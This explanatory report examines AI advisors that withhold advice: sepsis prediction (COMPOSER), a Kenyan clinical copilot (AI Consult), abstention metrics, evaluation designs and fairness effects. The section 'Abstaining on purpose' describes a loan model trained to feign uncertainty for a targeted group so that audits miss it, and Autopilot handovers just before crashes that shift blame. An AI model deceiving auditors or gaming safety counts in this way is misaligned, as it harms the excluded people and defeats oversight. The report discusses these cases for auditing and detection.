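### Missed guidance and the number of messages

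An advisor can rank its messages by how much each would improve the operator's decision. Suppose the engineers also know what operators chose unaided in the 1,000 replayed cases. The operators were right in 800 and the advisor in 840, but on different cases:

| Group | Cases | Only the advisor right | Only the operator right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches that operators rarely use | 100 | 55 | 5 |
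| Busy evenings | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Everything else | 700 | 65 | 105 |

The advisor sends messages for the first group, then the second, then the third. At two minutes per message, missed guidance falls as the workload rises:

| Messages | Minutes of reading | Missed guidance | Right decisions if the operator follows every message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 170 | 800 |
| 100 | 200 | 115 | 850 |
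| 300 | 600 | 65 | 880 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 840 |

Missed guidance falls steeply at first and then more slowly as the advisor sends more messages. The first 100 messages remove 55 cases of missed guidance, while the last 700 remove only 65. Choosing 100 messages at random would remove only 17 on average. If operators have time for 100 messages, the advisor should stop after the first group. If their time is unlimited, it should stop after the second, because its advice on the remaining cases would spoil more decisions than it improved. A company that tried to eliminate missed guidance would end up with 40 fewer right decisions than if the advisor had stopped there.

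### Alert fatigue

These figures assume that operators treat the three-hundredth message like the first. With alert fatigue, each extra message also makes people less likely to act on the others. If *n* messages would improve *G*(*n*) decisions on balance when followed, and operators follow a share *a*(*n*) of them, the actual improvement is *a*(*n*) × *G*(*n*). One more message, with an expected improvement of *g*, is worth sending only if

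*a*(*n*) × *g* > (fall in *a* from one more message) × *G*(*n*).

If operators in the control room followed every message, 100 messages would improve 50 decisions on balance and 300 would improve 80. If they follow 90% of 100 messages, the improvement falls to 45 decisions, and sending 300 is better only if they still follow more than 56%. If acceptance fell steadily from 90% at 100 messages to 60% at 300, the best number to send would be about 230, which would improve 49 decisions. Fatigue can therefore justify withholding individually useful messages, even when the operator has time to read them.

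How fast acceptance falls is much less certain. Wolczynski and colleagues found higher acceptance among self-rated experts after abstentions, which supports the idea of fatigue for some users. But their study compared only eight messages with six, in a single session, so it can't show what happens at 50 messages a shift, or whether acceptance declines gradually or collapses at some point.

A company's own records may not show whether sending operators more messages lowers their acceptance of advice, because busy shifts also bring harder cases and less time for each. Randomly varying the advisor's threshold between comparable shifts would separate these effects. The company should also check whether operators reject bad advice more often than good advice, since a fall in acceptance does no harm if they are only becoming more selective.

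The relevant number of messages is the total from every tool in the room. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe operators who work across several screens and must prioritise among them by hand. TenneT's planning tool is still a separate application with its own interface. If each tool is allowed three alarms, ten tools can still produce 30 at once. Leyli-abadi and colleagues favour a single interface that gathers events and ranks the tasks they create, which would also allow one standard to be applied to all of them.

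Sending too few messages is also risky. Marot and colleagues warn that operators who supervise a very reliable system may disengage, and then not know what or where the problem is when they have to step in. When there are fewer alarms, each is easier to notice, but the operator may need more information with it and more time to respond.

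## What happened when clinics deployed advisors that withhold advice?

Two tools in routine medical use limit what they show to staff. COMPOSER predicts sepsis in the emergency departments of a Californian health system, and abstains when a patient is unlike those it was trained on. AI Consult gives a judgement on every visit to a chain of clinics in Kenya, but interrupts the clinician only when it finds a serious problem.

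### How COMPOSER sets cases aside

Every hour, COMPOSER estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results and other records, although some of these are hours old and others are missing. According to *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021), the system first gives older measurements less weight and condenses the data into a short list of numbers. It then compares that list with reference examples from the training data. If the patient resembles them, the system calculates a risk score. If not, it labels the case "indeterminate".

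The comparison uses two reference sets, one of patients with sepsis and one of patients without it. A patient fits a set if more than 5% of the set's examples are at least as unusual for that set as the patient is. A patient who fits either set gets a score.

Fewer than 6% of the hourly checks in the tests were of patients with sepsis. In a single reference set with the same mixture, those patients might look unusual just because they are rare. With two sets, a patient with sepsis only has to resemble other patients with sepsis. The designers could also choose the examples for each set separately. They tried different limits on missing data and prediction error, and kept those that scored best on a measure that penalises missed sepsis more than false alarms.

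In more than six million hourly checks, the system labelled about 20% of those on patients without sepsis indeterminate, compared with 8% of those on patients with it. The rates varied by department:

| | Patients without sepsis | Patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 24.6–27.8% | 12.4–13.9% |
| Emergency departments | 13.6–16.1% | 6.5–9.9% |

If the reference sets were random samples, each would reject only about 5% of new patients of its own kind. The actual rates are higher because the designers selected the examples, so ordinary patients are not exchangeable with them. The 5% setting therefore does not guarantee any particular abstention rate.

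An indeterminate result is weak evidence against sepsis. Suppose 400 of 10,000 checks concern patients with sepsis. At the overall rates, 32 of those 400 and 1,920 of the other 9,600 would be indeterminate. Patients with sepsis would account for 1.6% of the indeterminate checks, compared with 4% of all checks. Most patients with sepsis also get a score at some other hour. In the median test group, the system labeled every relevant check indeterminate for only 1.1% of them.

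COMPOSER raised far fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network, but abstention may not be the only reason. In intensive care at a hospital that supplied no training data, the simpler network raised 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour and COMPOSER raised 0.043, a difference of about 0.25. COMPOSER abstained on roughly a quarter of the checks on patients without sepsis, so abstention could explain the whole difference only if nearly all of those checks would otherwise have produced false alarms. The simpler network also lacked COMPOSER's method of discounting old measurements, which may explain part of the difference.

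### Results in two emergency departments

UC San Diego Health introduced COMPOSER in its two emergency departments in December 2022. If a patient's score was above a threshold, a nurse who opened the patient's chart saw an alert with the main reasons for the score. The nurse could reply that they suspected no infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately.

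In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) report an average of 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses said they would notify a doctor in about 55% of cases, and closed only 5.9% of alerts without replying.

The study covered 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 23 months before the launch and 1,152 from the nearly five months after it. Of the patients treated after the launch, 9.5% died in hospital, while a statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without COMPOSER. The difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5) corresponds to 22 more survivors. The share of patients who received the full recommended package of tests, fluids and antibiotics was 53.4%, compared with a predicted 48.4%.

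More than half of the estimated reduction in deaths depends on the model's prediction that deaths would otherwise have risen. The observed death rate fell only 0.8 points from its pre-launch level of 10.3%, and the other 1.1 points come from the prediction. A rise is plausible because the months after the launch included a winter, when sepsis outcomes tend to be worse. But both departments started using COMPOSER at the same time, so there was no comparison group to test the prediction against.

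Deaths fell significantly at one of the two hospitals, an urban "safety net" hospital, but not at the other, which takes more specialised cases. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, suggest that the second hospital's patients had other illnesses that may have limited what earlier treatment could achieve. They also point out that staff may have behaved differently because they knew they were being observed.

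The number of alerts is another reason to doubt that alerts alone saved 22 lives. COMPOSER sent 235 alerts a month, or about 1,120 in the whole period. If about one in five was correct, as in earlier tests, there were about 225 correct alerts. If those patients had the average predicted risk of death, about 26 would have died without COMPOSER, and the alerts would have had to save 22 of them. The alerts may have been more accurate in use than in tests, or the patients sicker than average. Boussina and colleagues also suggest that introducing the system may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general, which could have helped patients who never triggered an alert.

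Antibiotics came sooner when nurses said they would notify a doctor. In the researchers' model, a typical 80-year-old man would receive antibiotics 7.7 hours after arrival in that case, compared with 14.5 hours if the nurse suspected no infection. The alert does not explain all of this difference, because nurses probably notified doctors about the patients who looked most ill. Most alerts probably concerned patients without sepsis, but the study did not measure the effects on them, such as unnecessary antibiotics.

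The hospitals introduced the risk score, the filter for unfamiliar cases, the alert and the staff training together, so none of these results isolates the effect of abstention. A version without the filter might have saved as many lives but raised more false alarms, or it might have saved fewer because nurses started ignoring the alerts.

### What nurses saw for an indeterminate case

Nurses probably saw nothing when COMPOSER labelled a case indeterminate. The alert appeared only for scores above the threshold, and Boussina and colleagues describe no other message. Nurses would also have seen no alert if the patient's risk was low, or if an earlier reply had paused alerts for 8 to 12 hours. COMPOSER's abstention thus worked as a filter against false alarms, but nurses could not tell when the system had been unable to assess a patient's risk.

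The designers, Shashikumar and colleagues, write in the 2021 paper that it is not obvious how staff should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by how much data is missing and how high the risk score would have been. A nurse might then order more laboratory tests for a patient with few measurements. They also suggest tracking the weekly or monthly rate of indeterminate cases, because a rise could show that the model needs retraining.

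The absence of an alert is especially misleading when data are missing. A patient who doesn't look ill may have few tests, and a model that fills the gaps with average values may return a low score. COMPOSER can reject such a case, but this helps the nurse only if the screen shows it. A message such as "Sepsis risk not assessed: no recent blood tests" would give the nurse something to act on. It would also mean more messages, since roughly one in seven checks in the emergency departments was indeterminate. To limit them, the system could show the label in the patient's chart and send a message only after several indeterminate checks in a row.

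### A second look at uncertain cases

A newer version of COMPOSER uses a language model to look for more information in doctors' notes and scan reports when its risk score is close to the alert threshold (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*). The earlier version sent an alert whenever the score reached 0.6. The new one sends an alert automatically above 0.75 and uses the language model for scores between 0.5 and 0.75.

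The language model checks the notes for signs such as fever, confusion or a positive flu test, but doesn't make the diagnosis. It checks for each sign three times and takes the majority answer. A separate calculator then ranks severe sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it. The system sends an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspected bacterial infection. When the researchers instead asked the language model directly whether the patient had sepsis, the system detected 34.4% of cases, compared with 72.1% using the full procedure.

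The team ran the new version on live data from the two emergency departments in May and June 2024. These are the results for 754 visits in which the score had exceeded 0.5 at least once:

| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alerts that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per 100 patient-hours | 3.4 | 0.9 |

The scoring rules make the improvement look larger than it was. An alert for a patient with sepsis counted as correct if the system ranked severe sepsis anywhere in its top five, but an alert for a patient without sepsis counted as false only if the system ranked severe sepsis first. If it ranked severe sepsis second for such a patient, it could still send an alert that wouldn't count as a false alarm. The system also ran silently, so nurses saw none of its alerts and the study can't show whether patients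 benefited.

The second look is for ambiguous cases, where the notes may contain information that the numbers lack. COMPOSER still rejects unfamiliar cases before calculating a score. The notes might help with those too, for instance by explaining why a patient's measurements are unusual, but the researchers did not test this.

### AI Consult's traffic lights

AI Consult reviews the decisions of clinical officers, who provide most primary care in Kenya after three years of training and an internship. Penda Health, which runs the clinics, built it on GPT-4o. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the tool returns one of three colours:

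- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a bell that the clinician may ignore.
- Red means a serious concern and opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early design showed nothing when the tool found no problems. Clinicians waited in case a warning was still coming, so Penda added the green tick. The team also had to limit red warnings about incomplete medical histories. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but collecting all of them would have required too large a change in how the clinics worked. According to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), the tool also initially flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't take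 routinely.

AI Consult interrupts only for serious concerns, but it does so often. At the start of the study, its first response was red for at least one section of the record in 45% of visits. COMPOSER's 235 alerts a month came to about three per 100 visits, in departments with about 100,000 visits a year. But AI Consult looks for any serious error in a visit, while COMPOSER looks for one disease. Still, interrupting only for serious problems doesn't guarantee few interruptions.

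Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the tool, and the study compared nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits. After an initial month of adjustments, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they were not feeling better eight days later (3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without). OpenAI funded the study, and staff from OpenAI and Penda wrote it.

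At first, clinicians left many red warnings unresolved. The tool also ran invisibly for clinicians without access, so researchers could see what it would have shown them. In the first month, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one red rating. Penda then appointed colleagues to promote the tool, coached individual clinicians, and showed them how often they left warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits ending with a red rating then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month and 13% afterwards, so the main result measures the tool and the coaching together.

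Clinicians with the tool also triggered fewer warnings over time. The share of their visits with a red first response fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% in the other group. Clinicians with the tool probably learned to avoid some of the errors, or at least to write notes that didn't trigger warnings. Their typical visit took 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 in the other group.

### "No concern" and "cannot judge"

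AI Consult has no colour for cases it cannot assess. It can prompt staff for information when it detects a gap, as when missing vital signs trigger a red warning. But if the notes omit a symptom and give no hint of it, the record may look complete and the tool may show green. Korom and colleagues describe three safety incidents in which the tool could not have helped, because staff had never entered the necessary details or the patient had left early.

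The doctors who rated the visits still found many errors where the tool's final response was green:

| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46.2% | 68.1% | 29.4% |
| Yellow | 35.3% | 54.0% | 32.5% |
| Green | 20.5% | 33.6% | 30.7% |

Errors in diagnosis and treatment were about twice as common after red as after green, so the colours are informative. One clinician praised the tool because it "helps one know when they are on the right track". But raters found an error in a third of the treatments with a green tick. Some of these may be differences of opinion, because agreement between raters was only fair. Even so, a clinician who takes green to mean that the treatment is correct will often be wrong.

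Errors in choosing tests were about equally common whichever colour rating the tool gave, so the rating gave clinicians no useful information about whether they had chosen the right tests. The tool's written suggestions may still have helped, since clinicians with access made 10% fewer of these errors. It would be better to show the suggestions without a colour until the ratings can separate good choices from bad ones.

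A fourth colour, such as grey, could mean "not assessed" and appear with a reason, such as "no examination recorded". Adding it to the display would be easy, but getting the language model to use grey instead of defaulting to green when it lacks the information to judge would be harder. Penda could test this by removing important details from old records and checking whether the tool's response changes from green to grey.

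### The randomised trial

AI Consult improved clinicians' work in a later randomised trial, but did not clearly improve patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis.

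Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. The researchers randomised clinicians rather than patients, and some clinics contributed far more patients to one group than to the other. After they adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

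A panel of experienced family doctors rated 2,000 of the visits. The odds of a better rating for diagnosis, notes and treatment plan were each about 70% higher for clinicians with the tool. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, points out in the University of Birmingham's summary, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, that many patients in primary care have conditions that get better without treatment. Better decisions may therefore make little difference to measured outcomes.

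The panel also reviewed 1,000 red warnings. It rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases, and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Much of the good advice therefore had less effect than it could have. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4o, but a more accurate model would not necessarily change this, because clinicians would still have to act on its advice.

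### How to isolate the effect of abstention

Because the Kenyan studies randomised access to AI Consult, they provide better evidence about the whole tool than the before-and-after study does about COMPOSER. But every clinician with access had the same colours and thresholds, so the studies can't show whether clinicians would have done better with fewer red warnings, more of them, or a message for cases the tool couldn't judge.

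AI Consult's invisible mode could help test whether a green tick makes clinicians less careful. If it does, clinicians who see the tick should make more errors than those for whom the tool logged green without showing it. The comparison should use each visit's first response, because clinicians with the tool often change their decisions until the warning disappears. Korom and colleagues combined the two groups when they reported errors by colour, so their published figures don't allow this comparison.

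A hospital using COMPOSER could randomly show "not assessed" for some indeterminate cases and nothing for others. Comparing deaths would be impractical because the two emergency departments treated about 240 patients with sepsis a month, and if COMPOSER never scored about 1% of them, that would be only two or three patients a month. A trial could more easily measure how soon nurses took the missing measurements and how many patients without sepsis received antibiotics as a result.

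## How can we measure whether refusals fall in the right places?

Engineers can learn a lot about an advisor's refusals from past cases before running a trial. For example, the table lists ten control-room cases for which the right action is known. System A recommended an action in each, and the cases are ordered from its most confident recommendation to its least. Each row shows what would happen if System A answered that case and all those above it.

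| Case | Confidence | Recommendation | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors as a share of all ten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 97% | Wrong | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 95% | Right | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 92% | Right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 90% | Right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 86% | Right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 81% | Right | 70% | 14% | 10% |
| 8 | 74% | Right | 80% | 12.5% | 10% |
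| 9 | 62% | Wrong | 90% | 22% | 20% |
| 10 | 55% | Wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives the risk–coverage curve. Researchers usually summarise it by the area under it, called AURC, and a lower value is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calculates it for *N* cases as

AURC = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) ÷ *N*,

where R_k is the selective risk on the *k* most confident cases. For system A, that is the average of the selective risk column, 22.4%.

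Papers calculate the area in slightly different ways, so their figures may not be comparable. *ShiftGuard* (2026) averages over all possible orders when several cases have the same confidence. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines. It also warns that pooling the results of five separately calibrated models can give an appreciably different area from averaging the five models' areas.

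### Why AURC can rank systems wrongly

System B also gets seven of the ten cases right, but its errors are its fifth, sixth and seventh most confident recommendations:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Positions of the errors | 2, 9, 10 | 5, 6, 7 |
| AURC | 22.4% | 19.7% |
| AUGRC | 12% | 15% |
| Selective risk at 40% coverage | 25% | 0% |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 12.5% | 37.5% |

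B has the better AURC, although A is better at giving its right recommendations more confidence than its wrong ones. If you pair each right recommendation with each wrong one, A is more confident in the right one in 15 of the 21 pairs, and B in 12.

The cause is A's error in second place, which makes up half of the first two answers, a third of the first three and so on, adding 19.3 points to A's AURC. The other two errors together add only 3.1. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) proposes dividing the errors by all the cases instead of only the answered ones, as in the last column of the first table. The average of that column is the AUGRC, the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve. Under AUGRC, the error in second place adds 9 points, and A comes out ahead. In a test with 1,000 cases, an error on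 the most confident case counts about 11 times as much as one in the middle under AURC, but only twice as much under AUGRC.

Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six sets of images. Replacing AURC with AUGRC changed which scores ranked in the top three on five of the six sets. On CIFAR-10, AURC ranked one method above another that was more accurate and better at ordering its cases. The lower-ranked method had made a few very confident errors on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. AURC can therefore penalise a system for mistakes in the test data.

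Which system to buy depends on how often the control room wants advice, so AUGRC can't settle the choice. A control room that wants advice in only four cases out of ten should choose B, which makes no errors at that coverage, while one that wants advice in eight should choose A. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a system can score well on area because it does well at coverages of 50–70%, yet miss too many critical cases at 80%. The area is useful for comparing methods in general, but a buyer needs the results at the threshold it will use.

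### A better model or a better ordering?

B's supplier could set the threshold so that B answers only four cases, then advertise it as 100% accurate. Accuracy on answered cases therefore means little without the coverage. Accuracy also depends on the choice of test cases. Adding 90 sunny afternoons that A gets right would raise its accuracy from 70% to 97%, even though A would do no better on any hard case. Buyers should compare systems on the same cases and at the same coverage.

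A system can also have a low selective risk either because its model is good or because its confidence separates right recommendations from wrong ones. Traub and colleagues show that AUGRC splits into these two parts:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *a* × (1 − *a*) + ½ (1 − *a*)².

Here *a* is the accuracy with no abstention, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right recommendation has the higher confidence. The last term is the lowest AUGRC that a model of that accuracy could have, and the rest comes from imperfect ordering. The table applies the formula to A, B and a third system, C, which gets nine cases right and makes its one error on its fifth most confident case. (The totals for A and B are 1.5 points lower than before because the formula joins the points of the curve with straight lines.)

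| | Accuracy | Pairs in the right order | From the model's errors | From the ordering | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 71% | 4.5% | 6% | 10.5% |
| B | 70% | 57% | 4.5% | 9% | 13.5% |
| C | 90% | 44% | 0.5% | 5% | 5.5% |

C has the best total but the worst ordering by confidence. If it declined the five cases it was least confident about, its selective risk would rise from 10% to 20%, because it got all five right. C should answer everything until its developers improve its confidence score.

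Doku proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on answered cases if and only if no band of confidence is more accurate than the cases above it. C does not meet this condition. Engineers can check for such bands on cases kept out of training before they turn abstention on.

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) isolates the ordering another way, by comparing a system's ordering with a perfect ordering of the same cases. If A's three errors had been its three least confident recommendations, its AURC would have been 6.5% instead of 22.4%. A better confidence score could therefore lower A's AURC by at most about 16 points without a better model. Traub and colleagues warn that a gap measured in AURC still depends partly on the model's accuracy, so it is a poor way to compare orderings across models.

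### Precision and recall for abstention

Abstention precision is the share of refusals that the advisor was right to make. Abstention recall is the share of the cases it should have declined that it did decline. The simplest definition of "should have declined" is that the recommendation would have been wrong. In the 1,000 replayed control-room cases, that gives:

| Threshold | Declined | Of these, wrong | Precision | Recall (of 160 errors) |
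|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 31% |
| 80% | 300 | 110 | 37% | 69% |
| 90% | 500 | 140 | 28% | 88% |

The 80% threshold had the lowest total loss when an error was counted as five times as bad as an abstention, even though its precision was only 37%. At that ratio, the advisor should decline a case with a 70% chance of being right, although seven in ten such refusals will withhold a correct recommendation. Even if every refusal followed the rule perfectly, precision could be little more than 20%.

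Abstention precision can also be higher for a worse model. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) describes two systems that each decline 40 hard cases out of 100. The stronger system would have answered 32 of the 40 correctly, and the weaker one 24. The weaker system therefore has an abstention precision of 40%, compared with 20% for the stronger one, only because more of its withheld answers are wrong. An earlier score that counts each withheld error as a success also ranks the weaker system higher, by 72% to 66%.

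Other definitions of "should have declined" need someone's judgement. A panel of experts could mark cases that the available data can't settle, much as some language-model tests include questions marked as unanswerable. Wednesday's refusal would then count as correct whichever way the wind turned. But experts may disagree, and they may know things that the advisor's inputs don't include. A hospital could instead count a refusal as correct if the nurse would do better without the advice. The same refusal could then be correct on a ward with experienced nurses and wrong on a ward without them.

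The organisation that bears the consequences should choose the definition before it sees the results. A supplier that chose afterwards could pick whichever definition made its product look best.

### Outcomes with and without the advisor

None of these measures accounts for the operator, who makes the final decision. An advisor that answers only when the operator already knows what to do could have perfect selective risk and still be useless. The quantity that matters is the outcome with the advisor minus the outcome without it.

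*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) measured this difference for the risk score that judges see in Dane County. For each of 1,891 arrests, chance determined whether the judge saw the score's recommendation, which was either to require cash bail or to release the person without it. If the judge requires bail, nobody learns whether the person would have behaved well without it, so the judge's error rate can't be calculated, either with or without the recommendation.

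We can still calculate the difference between the two. Suppose each group has 100 people. Without recommendations, the judge releases 75 without bail and 15 of them miss court. With recommendations, the judge releases 72 and 13 miss court. Wrong releases fall from 15 to 13, and right releases fall from 60 to 59. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, about the same number in each would have come to court without bail, so one fewer right release means one more unnecessary bail. Overall, the recommendations prevent one error per 100 people.

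In the real data, the recommendations made no significant difference to the judge's error rate, although the judge agreed with them in 75.5% of cases when they were shown and 69.9% when they were not. Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated when the recommendation was worth showing. For predicting new crimes, the best policy they found showed it only for people with high scores on several risks, and reduced errors by about one percentage point compared with never showing it. These were interim results. The method assumes that the recommendation affects people only through the judge's decision, which would be false if the judge told them what it was. The same judge handled cases with and without recommendations, so anything the judge learned from the recommendations could have influenced the other cases and made the measured difference smaller.

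To test abstention, a company needs three groups: people with no advisor, people with the advisor as designed, and people who also see the recommendations it would have withheld. Comparing the first two groups shows whether the advisor is worth having, and comparing the last two shows whether its refusals help.

### Finding missed guidance

If the advisor declines a case and keeps no record of what it would have recommended, nobody can tell whether the refusal did any harm. The easiest remedy is to log each hidden recommendation before the outcome is known. In the earlier control-room example, reviewers could use this log to find the 40 cases where the hidden recommendation was right and the operator was wrong. Showing those recommendations may have prevented fewer than 40 errors, because operators might have ignored some of them. Logging exposes nobody to doubtful advice, but it works only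 where someone can establish the right action afterwards, which is possible with a grid simulator but often not from a patient's record.

The alternative is to show some of the hidden recommendations at random and compare what people decide with and without them. Suppose the company shows 30 of the 300 recommendations that the 80% threshold would hide, and operators choose correctly in 24 of those cases (80%) and in 189 of the other 270 (70%). The estimated gain is 10 percentage points, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +25. With ten times as many cases and the same rates, it would run from about 5 to 15. This design measures the effect on real decisions, including how often people follow the advice, but it gives only the net effect, not how many decisions the advice improved and how many it made worse.

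Random release also lets an outsider estimate how accurate the hidden recommendations are, which Choe and colleagues do by treating them as missing data. Each released recommendation stands in for similar ones that stayed hidden, so one that had a 10% chance of release counts ten times. As with comparisons of treatments, this requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case must have some chance of release. In simulations, combining these weights with a model that predicts the missing scores gave intervals about half as wide as using the weights alone.

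#### Is random release ethical?

Releasing hidden advice means showing a nurse a recommendation that the system classified as too doubtful to show. Bad predictions can make diagnoses worse, as the experiment with clinicians found. But a hospital that never tests its threshold may be denying patients useful advice without knowing it.

Random release is easiest to justify for cases just below the threshold, where it is unclear whether showing the advice would help or harm. It is hard to justify for Friday's flood, where the advisor has no evidence for its 94%. A hospital could therefore release more recommendations near the threshold and none for novel patients, though it would then learn nothing about novel patients from the test. An ethics committee should approve the release rates, and the hospital should stop the test if patients who get the released advice do worse.

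An evaluator can avoid most of this risk by examining hidden recommendations without showing them to anyone who is treating a patient. Choe and colleagues suggest that regulators require suppliers to reveal an agreed minimum share of these recommendations to evaluators. Evaluators could then measure the advisor's accuracy while most of the supplier's secrets stayed protected, but they wouldn't learn how nurses respond to the advice.

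### Differences between groups

A confidence threshold that lowers selective risk on average can raise it for some groups. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 patients in a group: 30 of the 40 where its confidence is low and 30 of the 60 where it is high. If it declines the low-confidence cases, its accuracy on the patients it still answers for in that group falls from 60% to 50%. This can happen when the model has learned a shortcut that works for most people but leads it to make high-confidence errors in this group.

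*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports such effects in five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text. Average accuracy rose in all five as the models declined more cases. But when the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy fell in the group where the model was already least accurate. In a language task, declining half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 percentage points to 20.

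The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can learn to look for the tube instead, and then miss the fluid in patients who have no tube, who may be the ones nobody has diagnosed yet. As the model declined more cases, its accuracy in the worst X-ray group sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

Jones and colleagues also calculated what would have happened if each model had given the same numbers of right and wrong answers, but spread them over the groups at random. The worst groups would have done considerably better than they did. When the researchers trained models to be about equally accurate in every group before they declined any cases, declining improved accuracy in every group. That training requires knowing which group each training case belongs to.

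Choe and colleagues cite a 2021 method by Schreuder and Chzhen that uses partly random abstention to improve accuracy within a fairness constraint. Auditors could use Choe and colleagues' own method to estimate how accurate a tool for predicting reoffending would be in each demographic group if it answered every case. They should also compare how often each group gets advice, since a group that rarely gets it may lose out even if the advice is accurate.

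### Abstaining on purpose

A company could also use abstention to avoid serving customers it doesn't want. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical lender that labels certain applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a slow, demanding review. Many would give up, and a regulator would see few outright rejections.

The researchers showed that this is technically easy. They trained a loan model further so that it gave the right answer a probability of only about 60%, and the wrong one about 40%, for applicants under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home improvement loan. The model was still right on about 94% of these applicants, and its overall accuracy stayed at about 92%. An auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong, but requiring 80% confidence for a decision would exclude nearly all of these applicants.

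Checking calibration can expose the trick, because the model is right about these applicants much more often than its confidence suggests. Rabanser and colleagues propose that an auditor run the model on a set of reference cases and compare confidence with accuracy at each confidence level. For the loan model, the gap at the targeted level was 11 percentage points. A cryptographic proof shows that the figures come from the model the lender has committed to, without revealing the model. The proof took 0.42 seconds per case for the loan model, but over five minutes for one large image model.

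The check may miss the targeted applicants if the reference cases include few of them. A model can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination. A lender with a well-calibrated model could still treat applicants badly after the model abstains, so auditors should also compare how long each group waits after an abstention and how many of its members eventually get a loan.

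Abstaining at the last moment can also shift blame. Choe and colleagues cite a US investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that found 16 incidents in which the system handed control back to the driver just before a crash. If an evaluator counts only errors made while a system is in control, such handovers make the system look safer than it is.

### What an evaluator should report

The test cases should resemble those that the advisor will meet in use. An evaluator should report at least these figures, with the number of cases behind each:

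- Coverage and selective risk at the threshold in use, and selective risk at a few other coverages. *ShiftGuard* uses 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%.
- Accuracy with abstention switched off, and the AUGRC.
- Abstention precision and recall, with the definition of a correct refusal and the name of whoever chose it.
- The difference in outcomes with and without the advisor, with misses and false alarms counted separately.
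- An estimate of missed guidance from logs, or of the net effect of showing hidden advice from random release.
- Coverage, selective risk and calibration for each group that the advisor might serve badly, and what happened to people in that group after it declined.

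## Do current language models decline when they should?

Some newer advisors use a general language model instead of a model trained for one task. AI Consult, for example, uses GPT-4o. A novelty detector compares each case with the training data, but a language model's training data are vast and mostly undisclosed. Operators who asked such a model about Friday's flood could not check whether its training data included textbooks or accident reports about reversed flows. Even its developer would struggle to say how closely a text must match the flood to count as support for splitting B.

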